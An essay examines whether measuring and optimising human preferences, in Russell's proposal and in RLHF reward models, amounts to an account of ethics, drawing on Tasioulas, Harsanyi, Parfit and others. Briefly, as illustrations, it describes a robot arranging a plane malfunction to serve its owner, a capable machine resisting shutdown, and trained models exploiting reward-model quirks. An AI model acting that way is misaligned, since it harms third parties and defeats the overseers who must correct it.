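# Whether measuring and optimising human preferences with AI amounts to an account of ethics

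## What is being claimed, and what an account of ethics has to do

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. Human values are hard to turn into a computer program, so most researchers in the field have worked with human preferences, which are easier to handle. A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another, such as tea above coffee or one job candidate above another. The ranking itself does not include a reason.

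In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this outlook preferentism. Preferentists hold that preferences adequately represent human values, and that designers should therefore align an AI system with the preferences of the person it serves, or with some aggregate of preferences if it serves many people. They describe preferentism as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and some researchers assume it without arguing for it.

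In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a well-known case for building machines that measure and optimise human preferences. The philosopher John Tasioulas replied in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that Russell had mistaken a technique for a moral theory, and that it was a poor moral theory.

### The proposal and the charge

Russell was worried about keeping AI systems under control. Engineers have mostly built them on what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. A badly chosen objective does little harm in a weak machine, because someone can switch the machine off and try again. A highly capable machine would keep pursuing the bad objective and resist being switched off. The mistake in the objective can seem minor. Russell imagines a domestic robot that has to look after hungry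 children, finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the family's cat, because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but not about what the cat means to the family.

He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Safety comes mostly from the uncertainty. If a machine is unsure what its owner wants, her move towards the off switch is evidence about her preferences, and a machine built to serve those preferences will let her press it.

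Preferences in this scheme cover much more than tastes. Russell asks the reader to picture two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and to say which life they would prefer. The answer reflects everything the viewer cares about, including other people and animals. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) defines preferences technically, as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, there is a function u that gives each outcome x a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x). One of these conditions is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. A machine with access to u would have a definite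 quantity to maximise on her behalf.

However, the conditions concern only how preferences fit together, so someone who consistently ranks cruelty above kindness meets all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise expected utility theory in general for not specifying which preferences are acceptable.

Tasioulas thinks two questions are central to ethics: what it is to live a good or flourishing life, and what we owe to others. He reads Russell as answering both in terms of preferences. On this reading, a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are fulfilled, and the basic moral instruction is to fulfil people's preferences as much as possible. Answering a moral question then only requires finding out what people will prefer and which act or policy would best fulfil those preferences. Tasioulas therefore objects that ethics has been reduced to an exercise in "prediction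 and optimization".

Tasioulas thinks several objections are fatal to the view that ethics is a matter of satisfying people's preferences. If enough Roman spectators want to see a few Christians fed to the lions, the spectators' preferences may outweigh the Christians' preference to stay alive. People's preferences may also rest on prejudice or false information, or they may be adaptations to oppression. He argues that ethics includes reflection on what our preferences should be, so it cannot assume that our existing preferences settle what is valuable.

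Plato noticed that skilled artisans, such as cobblers and shipbuilders, overestimated how far their expertise extended, and Tasioulas thinks AI scientists do the same with optimisation. That may explain why an engineer would find preference utilitarianism attractive, but it isn't evidence that the theory is false.

### Whether the charge reaches Russell

Russell had already disowned much of this. Gardels had written in *Noema*, the magazine he edits, that people will never agree on one set of values for machines to follow. In a reply to the magazine, which Gardels relays in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell said that nobody he knew in alignment research believed in such a set, and pointed to a passage in his 2019 book that separates two meanings of "value". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to help resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI, value is roughly a synonym for utility,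 a measure of how desirable anything is, including pizza. Russell means the technical sense, and wants machines that bring him the right pizza and do not accidentally destroy the human race.

He thinks it would be a mistake to put values into a machine, because they are so hard to get right and an error could be catastrophic. The machine should instead learn to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer. He also doesn't aim to equip machines to resolve moral dilemmas. A dilemma has good arguments on both sides, which he thinks is not true of the survival of humanity, and machines could resolve most dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe.

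Tasioulas cites page 178 of *Human Compatible* for his reading of Russell. These disclaimers appear on that page in the American edition, but he used the London edition, where the numbering may differ. In 2022 he wrote that Russell "appears" to take maximising preferences as a moral axiom. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* (Tasioulas, 2025), he attributes the view to Russell without that qualification.

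Russell's reply looks good for a machine with one owner. The machine has to predict what she wants, and it is not obvious that it also needs a theory of right and wrong. But Russell does not think a machine can serve its owner and ignore everybody else. He describes a robot whose owner has forgotten her anniversary dinner and booked a meeting with a secretary-general for the same evening. The robot solves her problem by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell doubts that rules could contain a robot like this, because it would find loopholes faster than legislators could close them. The machine therefore has to take other people's preferences into account, which requires some way of deciding how much each person's preferences count. Russell finds it plausible to give everyone's preferences equal weight and maximise the sum of utilities.

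He defends the same sum in the exchange Gardels reports, as a way to accommodate people whose values differ. He adds that when preferences conflict, whoever decides must make trade-offs, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations or God. This seems right, and it undermines the disclaimer about dilemmas, because a machine that trades one person's interests against another's is settling moral questions, whatever its designers intended.

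Other passages in the book support Tasioulas. When Russell explains why a machine would accept being switched off, he takes doing something wrong to mean doing something "contrary to human preferences". He sides with the economist John Harsanyi, who held that only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good for that person, and he says that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences should be.

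Yet Tasioulas overstates his case when he writes that Russell's book hardly acknowledges that preference utilitarianism is contestable. Russell calls utilitarianism one proposal among many and spends several pages on objections by G. E. Moore, Robert Nozick and Derek Parfit. He also says that people must work out which moral theory avoids unacceptable consequences before they entrust major decisions to machines. In *If We Succeed* he lists as open problems how a machine should decide when it affects many people, what it should do about the preferences of evil individuals, and which version of a changing person it should try to help. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the problem of deciding for many people as the one most directly relevant to moral philosophy and the social sciences. Better forecasts of what people want would not answer any of these questions.

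Russell needs an account of ethics as soon as his machines act for more than one person, although he does not set out to give one. He turns to preference utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that most satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. Tasioulas's charge applies to that theory, and to Russell to the extent that he relies on it.

### Three claims about preferences

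A value, in the ordinary sense, is something such as honesty or friendship that people appeal to when they explain or defend a preference. A moral judgement is a judgement that something is right, wrong, owed or permitted, and other people can support or challenge it with reasons.

Russell's treatment of moral rules shows how a moral judgement differs from a preference. Suppose many people believe strongly that nobody should ever break a certain rule. Russell says a consequentialist, who judges choices by their expected consequences, can give that belief some weight because people's unhappiness when someone breaks the rule is a real consequence. But their belief is that breaking the rule is wrong, not that it will make them unhappy. They may be correct or mistaken about that, and Russell's calculation leaves this question out even though it includes their unhappiness.

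Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, makes a similar point from a Kantian position. She too reads Russell as a preference utilitarian, and she objects that people act for moral reasons as well as to get what they prefer. Her example is a patient who fears pain and so refuses a treatment she needs. A machine that serves the patient's ranking of whole future lives might conclude that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into it. Wright anticipates that Russell could answer that the patient's preferences about being manipulated also count. She says that such a machine would still, at best, treat the patient like a child who won't take her medicine, whereas a machine that respected her as an agent would start from her refusal and only then help her with the fear.

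Much of the dispute becomes clearer once one separates three claims that people make on behalf of preferences.

The evidential claim is that preferences are fallible signs of what is good or right. If most patients who have tried two drugs prefer the one with fewer side effects, that is a reason to think it is better for them, though further facts could overturn that conclusion. The target claim is the practical one that satisfying preferences is a workable aim to build into a machine and keeps the machine useful and under control. The constitutive claim is that preferences are what makes an act right, so there is no further fact about rightness that preferences, taken together, could get wrong.

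A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Given his disclaimers, Russell in effect asserts only the target claim. Someone else might regard preferences as good evidence but a bad target, and one of Russell's own arguments could support that position. He argues that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks changed users as well as learning what they liked, because people with more extreme views click more predictably. A preference that a machine has created in order to satisfy it is poor evidence of anything, but that does not discredit preferences people form in other ways. A convinced preference utilitarian could accept the constitutive claim but doubt the target claim, because they think machines aiming directly at preferences would satisfy fewer of them.

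The word "evidence" causes particular confusion. In Russell's scheme, human behaviour is evidence of preferences, but he does not present preferences as evidence of anything further. His machine is uncertain what people prefer, and he allows that people may be uncertain too. Someone convinced that she hates durian, for example, may find it sublime when she comes across a piece in her fruit salad. She was wrong about what she would like, but the three principles do not address the separate uncertainty about whether what she likes is good.

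Moral philosophers draw a related distinction between a standard of rightness, which states what makes acts right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The constitutive claim is about the standard, while the target claim recommends a procedure for machines. A standard and a procedure need not match, as Russell shows with a passage from John Stuart Mill. Mill thought people can hold that happiness is the aim of morality and still follow ready-made rules, just as sailors take the finished calculations of the Nautical Almanac to sea instead of working them out there. Russell adds that a chess program reaches checkmate more often with a stored catalogue of openings than by reasoning out every move from the start.

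This blunts one of the objections to utilitarianism in Tasioulas's lecture *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Tasioulas calls it a double fantasy that people could survey all their options and calculate the best one, and that they would then sacrifice their own interests to the result. This is hard to dispute as a description of people, but it counts against calculation as a procedure, and Mill had already recommended a different one. The Roman arena is a more serious objection. Even if a machine with perfect information did the sum without error, the answer would still be to release the lions if the crowd were large and bloodthirsty enough, so here the fault must lie in the standard rather than the procedure.

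The distinction also limits what preferentists can conclude if assistants built to follow preferences turn out to be helpful and safe. That result would show that following preferences is a good procedure for those assistants in that job, and several standards could explain why. A utilitarian might approve of the assistants because they satisfy many preferences, and a Kantian might approve because doing as users ask respects their choices.

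### Four tests for an account of ethics

To judge the constitutive claim one needs some idea of what an account of ethics should contain. Four requirements, mostly drawn from Tasioulas's own demands, will serve as tests:

1. It has to include a view of what makes a life good for the person living it.
2. It has to include a view of what people owe one another.
3. It has to leave room for criticising the preferences people already have.
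4. It has to yield reasons that one can offer to the people an act affects, including those who lose by it.

A target for machines doesn't have to pass any of these tests. Russell's principles would achieve his main aim even if they did no more than keep machines from destroying the human race.

The first two tests are not biased against preferentism, although the list relies on a critic of that view. In his 2023 lecture, Tasioulas grants that utilitarianism answers both of his questions. It says that the good life consists of pleasure or satisfied preferences, and that people owe it to others to maximise the total. He calls this a "hollowed out" ethics because he thinks these answers are bad, which is a judgement to argue case by case.

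Russell seems committed to the third test. He writes in *Human Compatible* that no sensible person would now want to emulate the preferences of second-century Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and he ends the book by calling for a cultural movement to reshape people's preferences towards autonomy and ability and away from self-indulgence. He must therefore think that some preferences are better than others. A preferentist can try to explain "better" in terms of preferences, for example as what people would want if they knew more. Whether or not that explanation succeeds, anyone who offers it accepts that "better" has to be explained.

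The fourth test is the most open to dispute. Tasioulas gives the example of a defendant sentenced by an algorithm. He doubts that even a transparent procedure would offer an explanation in which the defendant could find intelligible reasons for being sent to prison. A utilitarian may reply that an act can be right whether or not anyone justifies it to the person it harms, since justifying it is a separate act with its own consequences. Or she may say that preferentism does provide a reason, which is that your preferences counted exactly as much as anyone else's and the others outweighed them. The Christian in the arena could understand that, but it is much less clear that it gives her any reason to accept what is about to happen.

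## How AI systems measure and optimise preferences

Russell's machine would learn how its owner ranks complete futures. Developers of today's AI systems use much smaller comparisons, mostly between two answers to the same request. Their standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model (a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text) that they have already trained to follow instructions. They collect people's comparisons of its answers and use them to train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a single score. Then they train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

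### From comparisons to scores

Anthropic's researchers described an early version in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose one and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, so a strong preference counted no more than a moderate one.

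These are elicited preferences, which people state when someone asks. Economists more often work with revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose in ordinary life. In both cases people choose inconsistently, so anyone who wants to work back from choices to scores needs a model of how people err. The most common one in AI, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability that a person chooses option c is

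P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

If there are only two answers, A and B, and β is set at 1, the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley–Terry model. With r(A) and r(B) as the scores of the two answers,

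P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that developers adjust the reward model until it makes the choices they observed as probable as possible. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 70 choose A. The best fit gives A a 70% chance of winning, and the formula then requires r(A) − r(B) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. A real reward model is a neural network that developers fit to many thousands of comparisons at once, and it can score answers that nobody has compared.

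Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question would not change the predicted choices or, as Rafailov and colleagues show, the trained system. The scale therefore has no zero point above which answers are good. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer on offer is wrong.

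The gap also does not show how the split arose. It is 0.85 whether all hundred annotators were wavering and leaned slightly towards A, or seventy were certain of A and thirty were certain of B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats conflicting choices as noise around a shared judgement, although it works as a kind of voting rule when people really disagree.

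### Training against the score

The developers now train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Write π for the probabilities that the new model assigns to answers, π₀ for those of the original model, and k for the strength of optimisation. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − (1/k) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the request and y the answer. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drift: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the answers the new model gives. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards unusual answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer and repeat it.

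This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y))

Shifting a little probability from B to A changes the average score in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and changes the penalty in proportion to (1/k) times the difference between ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) and ln(π(B)/π₀(B)). At the optimum these two changes are equal, so the new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by exp(k × (r(A) − r(B))).

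In the example the gap is 0.85. If the original model produced A and B equally often, then at strength 1 the new model produces A 2.3 times as often as B, matching the 70–30 split among the annotators. At strength 5 it produces A about 69 times as often, and if these are the only two answers, B appears roughly once in seventy replies. This near-unanimity comes from the value of k, which the developers chose, and not from any greater agreement among the annotators. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can in this way turn a small error in the scores into a large change in behaviour.

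Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to eliminate the separate reward model. The solution ties each answer's score to the ratio between the answer's probabilities after and before training, so developers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. This method is simpler to run, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and optimises the same objective.

### What annotators are asked

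Developers usually ask annotators to apply a criterion, even though the word "preference" suggests that annotators report what they want. Anthropic, for example, asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest reply in ordinary conversations. In a separate task, the crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

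OpenAI gave more guidance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reproduces part of the instructions for the people who carried out its final evaluations. These evaluators had to check whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they had to put truth and harmlessness before helpfulness. They could favour a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless if the stakes were not high. The instructions defined harm broadly, to include damage to the environment and to institutions that human well-being depends on.

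Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the resulting data judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". An annotator might judge that an answer is good as a summary, or good at following the instructions, without judging that it is good overall or good for the person who asked. The harm task shows this most clearly, because a crowdworker who picks the more harmful reply is not saying that they want it. Even in the helpfulness task, someone can see which of two crash diets is better explained and still think the user would be better off with neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a reward model fitted to such judgements can be a reasonable guide within the setting where they were collected, but does not represent anyone's preferences across their whole life.

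Tasioulas's criticism fits RLHF less neatly than it fits preference utilitarianism. An annotator who judges a reply harmful draws on her understanding of harm and may have moral reasons for her verdict, but the reward model is given only the verdict. Some ethical decisions were also made in writing the annotators' instructions, where OpenAI ranked truthfulness above helpfulness for most tasks without deriving that ranking from annotators' preferences.

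*Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives the common rationale that developers use preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. This rationale is reasonable for poems but weaker for judgements of harm, because an annotator can be wrong about whether a reply would help a poisoner.

### Why choices do not determine preferences

Annotators' choices also depend on what they believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a quick route along the edge of a cliff or a slow one well away from it. An annotator who thinks the car will drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and if she is wrong, training on her choice could send the car over the edge. The paper also reports an experiment in which changing participants' beliefs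 about what a system could do changed the preferences they gave. Someone who chooses the slow route might care little about time, or might care a great deal about it but not trust the car.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function, which records what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation could work out what she wants.

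An AI system cannot work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone, because her behaviour also depends on her planner, the process that turns her wants into actions. Suppose a woman buys a bar of chocolate every evening. The natural explanation is that she likes chocolate and is fairly good at getting what she likes. But her behaviour also fits a reward function, or scoring of what she wants, that gives the highest score to whatever she does, so that she never makes a mistake. It fits a reward function that is zero everywhere, combined with a planner that produces the same actions whatever she wants. It also fits the hypothesis that she hates chocolate and reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy her. Watching her for longer would not help, because these explanations all predict the same behaviour. In fact, for any set of wants, there is some planner that would produce what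 she does.

The Boltzmann formula has a small version of the same problem. It uses β and U only as a product, so its predictions stay the same if both change sign, or if one is doubled and the other halved. The size of the 0.85 gap in the worked example depends on the Bradley–Terry model fixing β at 1, and A's ranking as the better answer depends on the model's assumption that people choose better answers more often than worse ones.

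When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. The explanation on which the woman never errs is about as short as any could be, since it needs little beyond a description of her behaviour. The explanation on which she wants the reverse of what she seems to want is hardly longer than the natural one, because it only adds two minus signs. The natural explanation is probably longer than the ones on which she never errs or wants nothing, since it has to describe her biases in detail. For instance, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods. To say how much someone values a bar of chocolate, one has to say how much of her offer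 was that kind of error. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the natural explanation is longer than these two, but the result about reversed wants does not depend on that conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out each other's wants all the time, and mostly agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what reasonable behaviour looks like, which they did not get from observation alone and which a machine would also need. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. An observer who assumes this can set aside the chocolate-hater who always acts against her own preferences, and can give more weight to decisions a person thought about for longer. The proposal is plausible, and it supports Armstrong and Mindermann's main point because it adds an assumption about how rational people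 are.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of David Hume's problem that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants is itself a fact, and an observer who discovered it would still not know whether she ought to have what she wants. The theorem matters to ethics more modestly, because two observers with identical records of someone's behaviour can disagree about which of her actions were mistakes. If she checks her phone a hundred times a day, one may say that she wants to and the other that she keeps giving in to a habit she would rather lose. People often settle such disagreements with some idea of what is good for her.

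### Precision and validity

A reward model can give scores to several decimal places, and developers can test how well it predicts new comparisons, but they still need to know what the scores measure. Psychologists distinguish a test's reliability, which is how consistent its results are when it is repeated, from its validity, which is how well it measures what its designers meant it to measure.

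Human ratings can be inconsistent even when they come from the same person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two collections of ratings. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, where people rated how harmful requests were, an annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These are extreme cases, but when the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. Some of these people may have had no settled view before they had to give a rating.

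The less consistent annotators also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The verdicts of those who remained are not necessarily more trustworthy. Someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from people who call nearly everything very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

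Annotators can also be consistent while measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third who takes it to mean practical. Each might rate consistently over time, so repeating the ratings would not reveal that they are scoring different qualities.

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately without measuring what it is meant to measure. Anthropic's researchers told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A reward model that learned to favour such links would predict the crowdworkers' choices better but measure honesty less well. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on average, compared with the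 50% expected by chance.

Further tests on the same data might not expose the fault. In one experiment, the researchers divided their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained language models against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the language models were exploiting its quirks. This check is useful, but it would not detect a preference for broken links, because the same pool of crowdworkers supplied both halves.

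Even a valid measure may measure the wrong quality. Ghafouri and colleagues imagine a health assistant that learns to say what patients rate as comforting at the time, rather than what helps them in the long run. Its developers could predict those ratings perfectly and have an excellent measure of comfort.

How much this matters depends on which claim someone makes about preferences. For the target claim, predicting what annotators approve of may be enough. Someone who makes the evidential claim must also check that the annotators' approval tracks what is good reasonably closely. RLHF has little bearing on the constitutive claim, because it collects judgements of answers rather than people's preferences about their own lives and the world.

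### How far developers still rely on comparisons

By 2026 developers also had sources of reward other than human feedback. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, for example against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, some write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and have a language model judge each answer against them and combine the results into a score. Someone still has to decide what deserves a reward, since even a correct proof can be needlessly long or badly written. Developers can also have an AI system compare answers using written principles, as Anthropic did for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

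AI training still includes comparisons. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material. The company may also train on conversations that users rate with its feedback buttons. It uses synthetic data from other AI models too, and does not say how many of the preferences came from people.

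Human judgement can also enter training indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, ends with an RLHF stage, but its developers collected no new human comparisons for it. They took requests from a public dataset, ignored the human choices that came with them, and used an existing reward model to score the answers. They left out requests with complicated instructions because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer had followed them.

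Cost is one reason developers replace human comparisons with AI feedback or existing reward models. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for human comparisons as small, and says that many new teams use these substitutes. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of the comparisons behind their latest models came from people. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that human feedback may become less important, but say that preference data remain central to safety training, where annotators have to judge what is harmful or acceptable.

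## Whether getting what one prefers makes a life go well

Even if a machine overcame these problems and measured a woman's preferences exactly, that would not settle whether satisfying them would make her better off. Philosophers use "well-being" for what is good for a person in itself, rather than as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three standard kinds. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, while desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

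The preference theory is a desire theory. It holds that one life is better for a person than another if it satisfies her preferences better. A preference is satisfied in this sense when things are as the person prefers them to be, even if she feels no satisfaction and never finds out.

### The case for preferences

Harsanyi, the economist whom Russell follows on this point, argued for the preference theory partly by attacking hedonism. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he observes that people want success and other people's love and respect as well as pleasant states of mind, and that they would not settle for an illusion of these, even one they could never detect. He also mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A hedonist seems forced to say that Freud made his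 life worse, whereas a preference theorist can say that he got what mattered to him.

Harsanyi argued against objective theories using what he called the principle of preference autonomy, which makes a person's own wants and preferences the final test of what is good for her. De Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, rejects the principle but explains its appeal well. Suppose an official has one basket of goods to give to either of two people in similar circumstances, one of whom drinks and might trade the basket for alcohol. Under the principle, the official may not favour the other on the ground that sobriety is a better thing to want. De Vita thinks the theory gets its strength from this resistance to paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good.

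However, the example supports a rule for officials more than a theory of well-being. Someone could believe that the second person would be better off drinking less and also that this is none of the official's business.

Harsanyi thought that people can be wrong about what is good for them. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), he separates a person's manifest preferences from his true ones and holds that only the true ones determine his good. Manifest preferences are those his behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

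His later paper applies the distinction to Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment and drug B would do almost nothing for him, but Ron prefers B because he believes it is the best. Harsanyi says that Ron's informed preference is for A, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts. This is surely right, but the case is easy because Ron wants to get well and is wrong only about the means. It is much less clear how full information would change a person's aims.

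De Vita worries that talk of true preferences reintroduces paternalism, since a policymaker could decide what he wants for people and then claim that they truly prefer it. That could happen, but any theory that allows people to be mistaken about their own good carries the same risk, and a theory that didn't allow such mistakes would imply that drug B is good for Ron. Ron's protection from his doctors comes from the separate principle that they need his consent, which an objective list theorist can also accept.

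### Getting what one wants without benefiting

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, the stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences of every kind, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he found implausible. Better information would not solve this problem, because his preference did not rest on a mistake. Heathwood discusses the case at length in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*.

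Parfit's remedy was to count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much. A devoted supporter's desire for her team to win is about the team, yet a victory seems good for her. Unlike in the stranger's case, she normally knows the result. A preference theorist could therefore require both that the preference be satisfied in the world and that the person be aware of it, which would exclude both the stranger's case and Harsanyi's illusions. This may be the most promising repair, but Heathwood reports that no solution has won general acceptance.

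Self-sacrifice raises a similar problem. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade because, all things considered, he prefers his comrades' survival to his own. If the best outcome for him is the one he most prefers, then dying was best for him and he sacrificed nothing. According to Heathwood, the philosopher Mark Overvold proposed in 1980 that the only desires that count towards a person's welfare are those for states of affairs that require the person's own existence at the time. The comrades can survive without the soldier, so his desire for their survival does not count, and his death is a loss to him.

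Harsanyi's own example of parents who make great sacrifices for their children raises the problem again. He complains that hedonists cannot make sense of these parents, who act for their children's sake rather than for their own happiness. He is right that their motive is not their own pleasure. But if their informed preference is to make the sacrifice, his theory implies that making it is best for them, and then it is hard to see how it is a sacrifice.

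These cases matter for Russell's proposal because a utility function over complete futures would measure how well the whole world was going by a person's own standards. Its value could rise while her own life got worse, as happens with the soldier. A machine that maximised it might be doing exactly what she wanted, but nobody could infer her well-being from the function's value.

### The drug in the water supply

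Tasioulas objects that pleasure and preference satisfaction are both end states, which a person could in principle reach while remaining passive, for instance if the government put a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks that well-being consists mainly in successful engagement with valuable pursuits. He concludes that if automation takes away the fulfilment people find in work, a universal basic income will not be enough unless they can find similar fulfilment elsewhere, for example in art, friendship or play.

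As it stands, the drug example is a stronger objection to hedonism than to the preference theory. A woman who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by feeling as if she had written one. Most people have many such preferences about what they do, and a defender of the theory can say that the drug would leave these unsatisfied, however cheerful people felt.

The drug is a problem for the theory only if it changes what people want as well as how they feel. If everyone who drank the water lost interest in novels, friends and work, and wanted only another glass, the water company could satisfy their preferences completely. This example is more disturbing, and something similar happens without any drug.

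### Learning not to want

In Aesop's fable a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers use "adaptive preference" for a preference that a person has come to hold because better options were out of reach. Such preferences are the basis of an argument against the preference theory, which goes as follows:

1. When people cannot have something, they sometimes stop wanting it.
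2. If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, someone who has stopped wanting a thing loses nothing by going without it.
3. People who have stopped wanting things such as schooling or freedom are nevertheless worse off without them.
4. Therefore well-being does not consist in satisfied preferences.

The social theorist Jon Elster gives the fullest defence of the first premise, in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection. He thinks that people adapt their preferences without noticing, because it is painful to go on wanting what they can't get. A Stoic, by contrast, deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have. Adaptation also differs from learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, or he may simply have got used to it. If he moves back and comes to prefer the farm again, that suggests he had only got used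 to the city.

Elster offers two further signs of whether a want is autonomous. If someone knows she is equally free to do a thing or not to do it, necessity has not produced her wish to do it. A preference is also suspect if narrowing a person's options reverses her ranking of those that remain. Elster imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, wants above all to be a guard. Both signs are useful, though Elster admits that he has no general definition of an autonomous want.

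The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people who give up hope of one thing usually go on wanting others. A woman who no longer dreams of a better house may still want very much not to be hungry, and that desire counts under the preference theory. De Vita gives the example of a boy in north-eastern Brazil who cannot attend school because he has to work. He and his parents may well rank more income above schooling. De Vita thinks his circumstances have distorted this preference, but the boy may be choosing the best of bad options. If he would choose school as soon as his family could afford to eat, he does not have what he most prefers, and a preference theorist can say that he is badly off.

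That reply probably covers many of the cases that people describe as adaptive, but it does not cover the person the third premise is about, whose resignation is complete. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes the economist Amartya Sen on a man who is ill, hungry and homeless but ranks high in desire fulfilment because he has learned to take pleasure in "small mercies". Sen and Williams add that a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach, argues that certain opportunities should be available to women even where long traditions have taught them not to ask.

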